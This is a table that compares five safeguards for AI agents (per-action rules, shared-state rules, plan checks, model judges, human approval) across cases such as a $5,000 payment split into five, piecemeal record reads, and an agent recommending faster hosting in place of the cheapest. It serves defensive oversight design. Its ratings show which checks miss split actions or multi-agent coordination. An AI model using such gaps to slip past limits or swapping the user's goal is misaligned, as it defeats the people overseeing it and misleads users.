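| Case | Coded rule for one action | Rule with shared state | Plan check | Model judge | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 split into five payments | **Full**, if the rule uses the invoice total from the finance system | **Full**: the running total reaches the limit | **Partial**: the plan may show five payments, but the agent can change it | **Partial**: the judge may accept the split | **Partial**: small payments may never reach a person |
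| 200 customer records read one by one | **None**: each lookup is allowed | **Full**: a counter stops the reads at a set limit | **Partial**: a planned loop is visible, later additions are not | **Partial**: the judge may notice that the reads exceed the request | **None**: nobody approves single lookups |
| Five agents contact one customer | **None**: each message is allowed | **Full**: all five agents share one counter | **None**: each plan has one message | **None**: each judge sees one agent's work | **None**: each request looks like the first |
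| Approver doesn't see the lawsuit or failed audit | **Partial**: the rule can require listed documents, but not unforeseen ones | **Partial**: the state can show what the agent read, but not what it never looked up | **Partial**: the plan can include a search for known risks | **Partial**: the judge needs the missing facts from another source | **Partial**: the approver can ask for more, but may not know what is missing |
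| Agent recommends faster hosting instead of the cheapest | **None**: every source it used is allowed | **None**: no total or forbidden sequence reveals the change | **Partial**: a fixed plan can rank by price, but the agent may replan | **Partial**: the judge can compare the final answer with the request, but may accept the change | **Partial**: the user may notice if the screen shows the original question and the cheaper offer |
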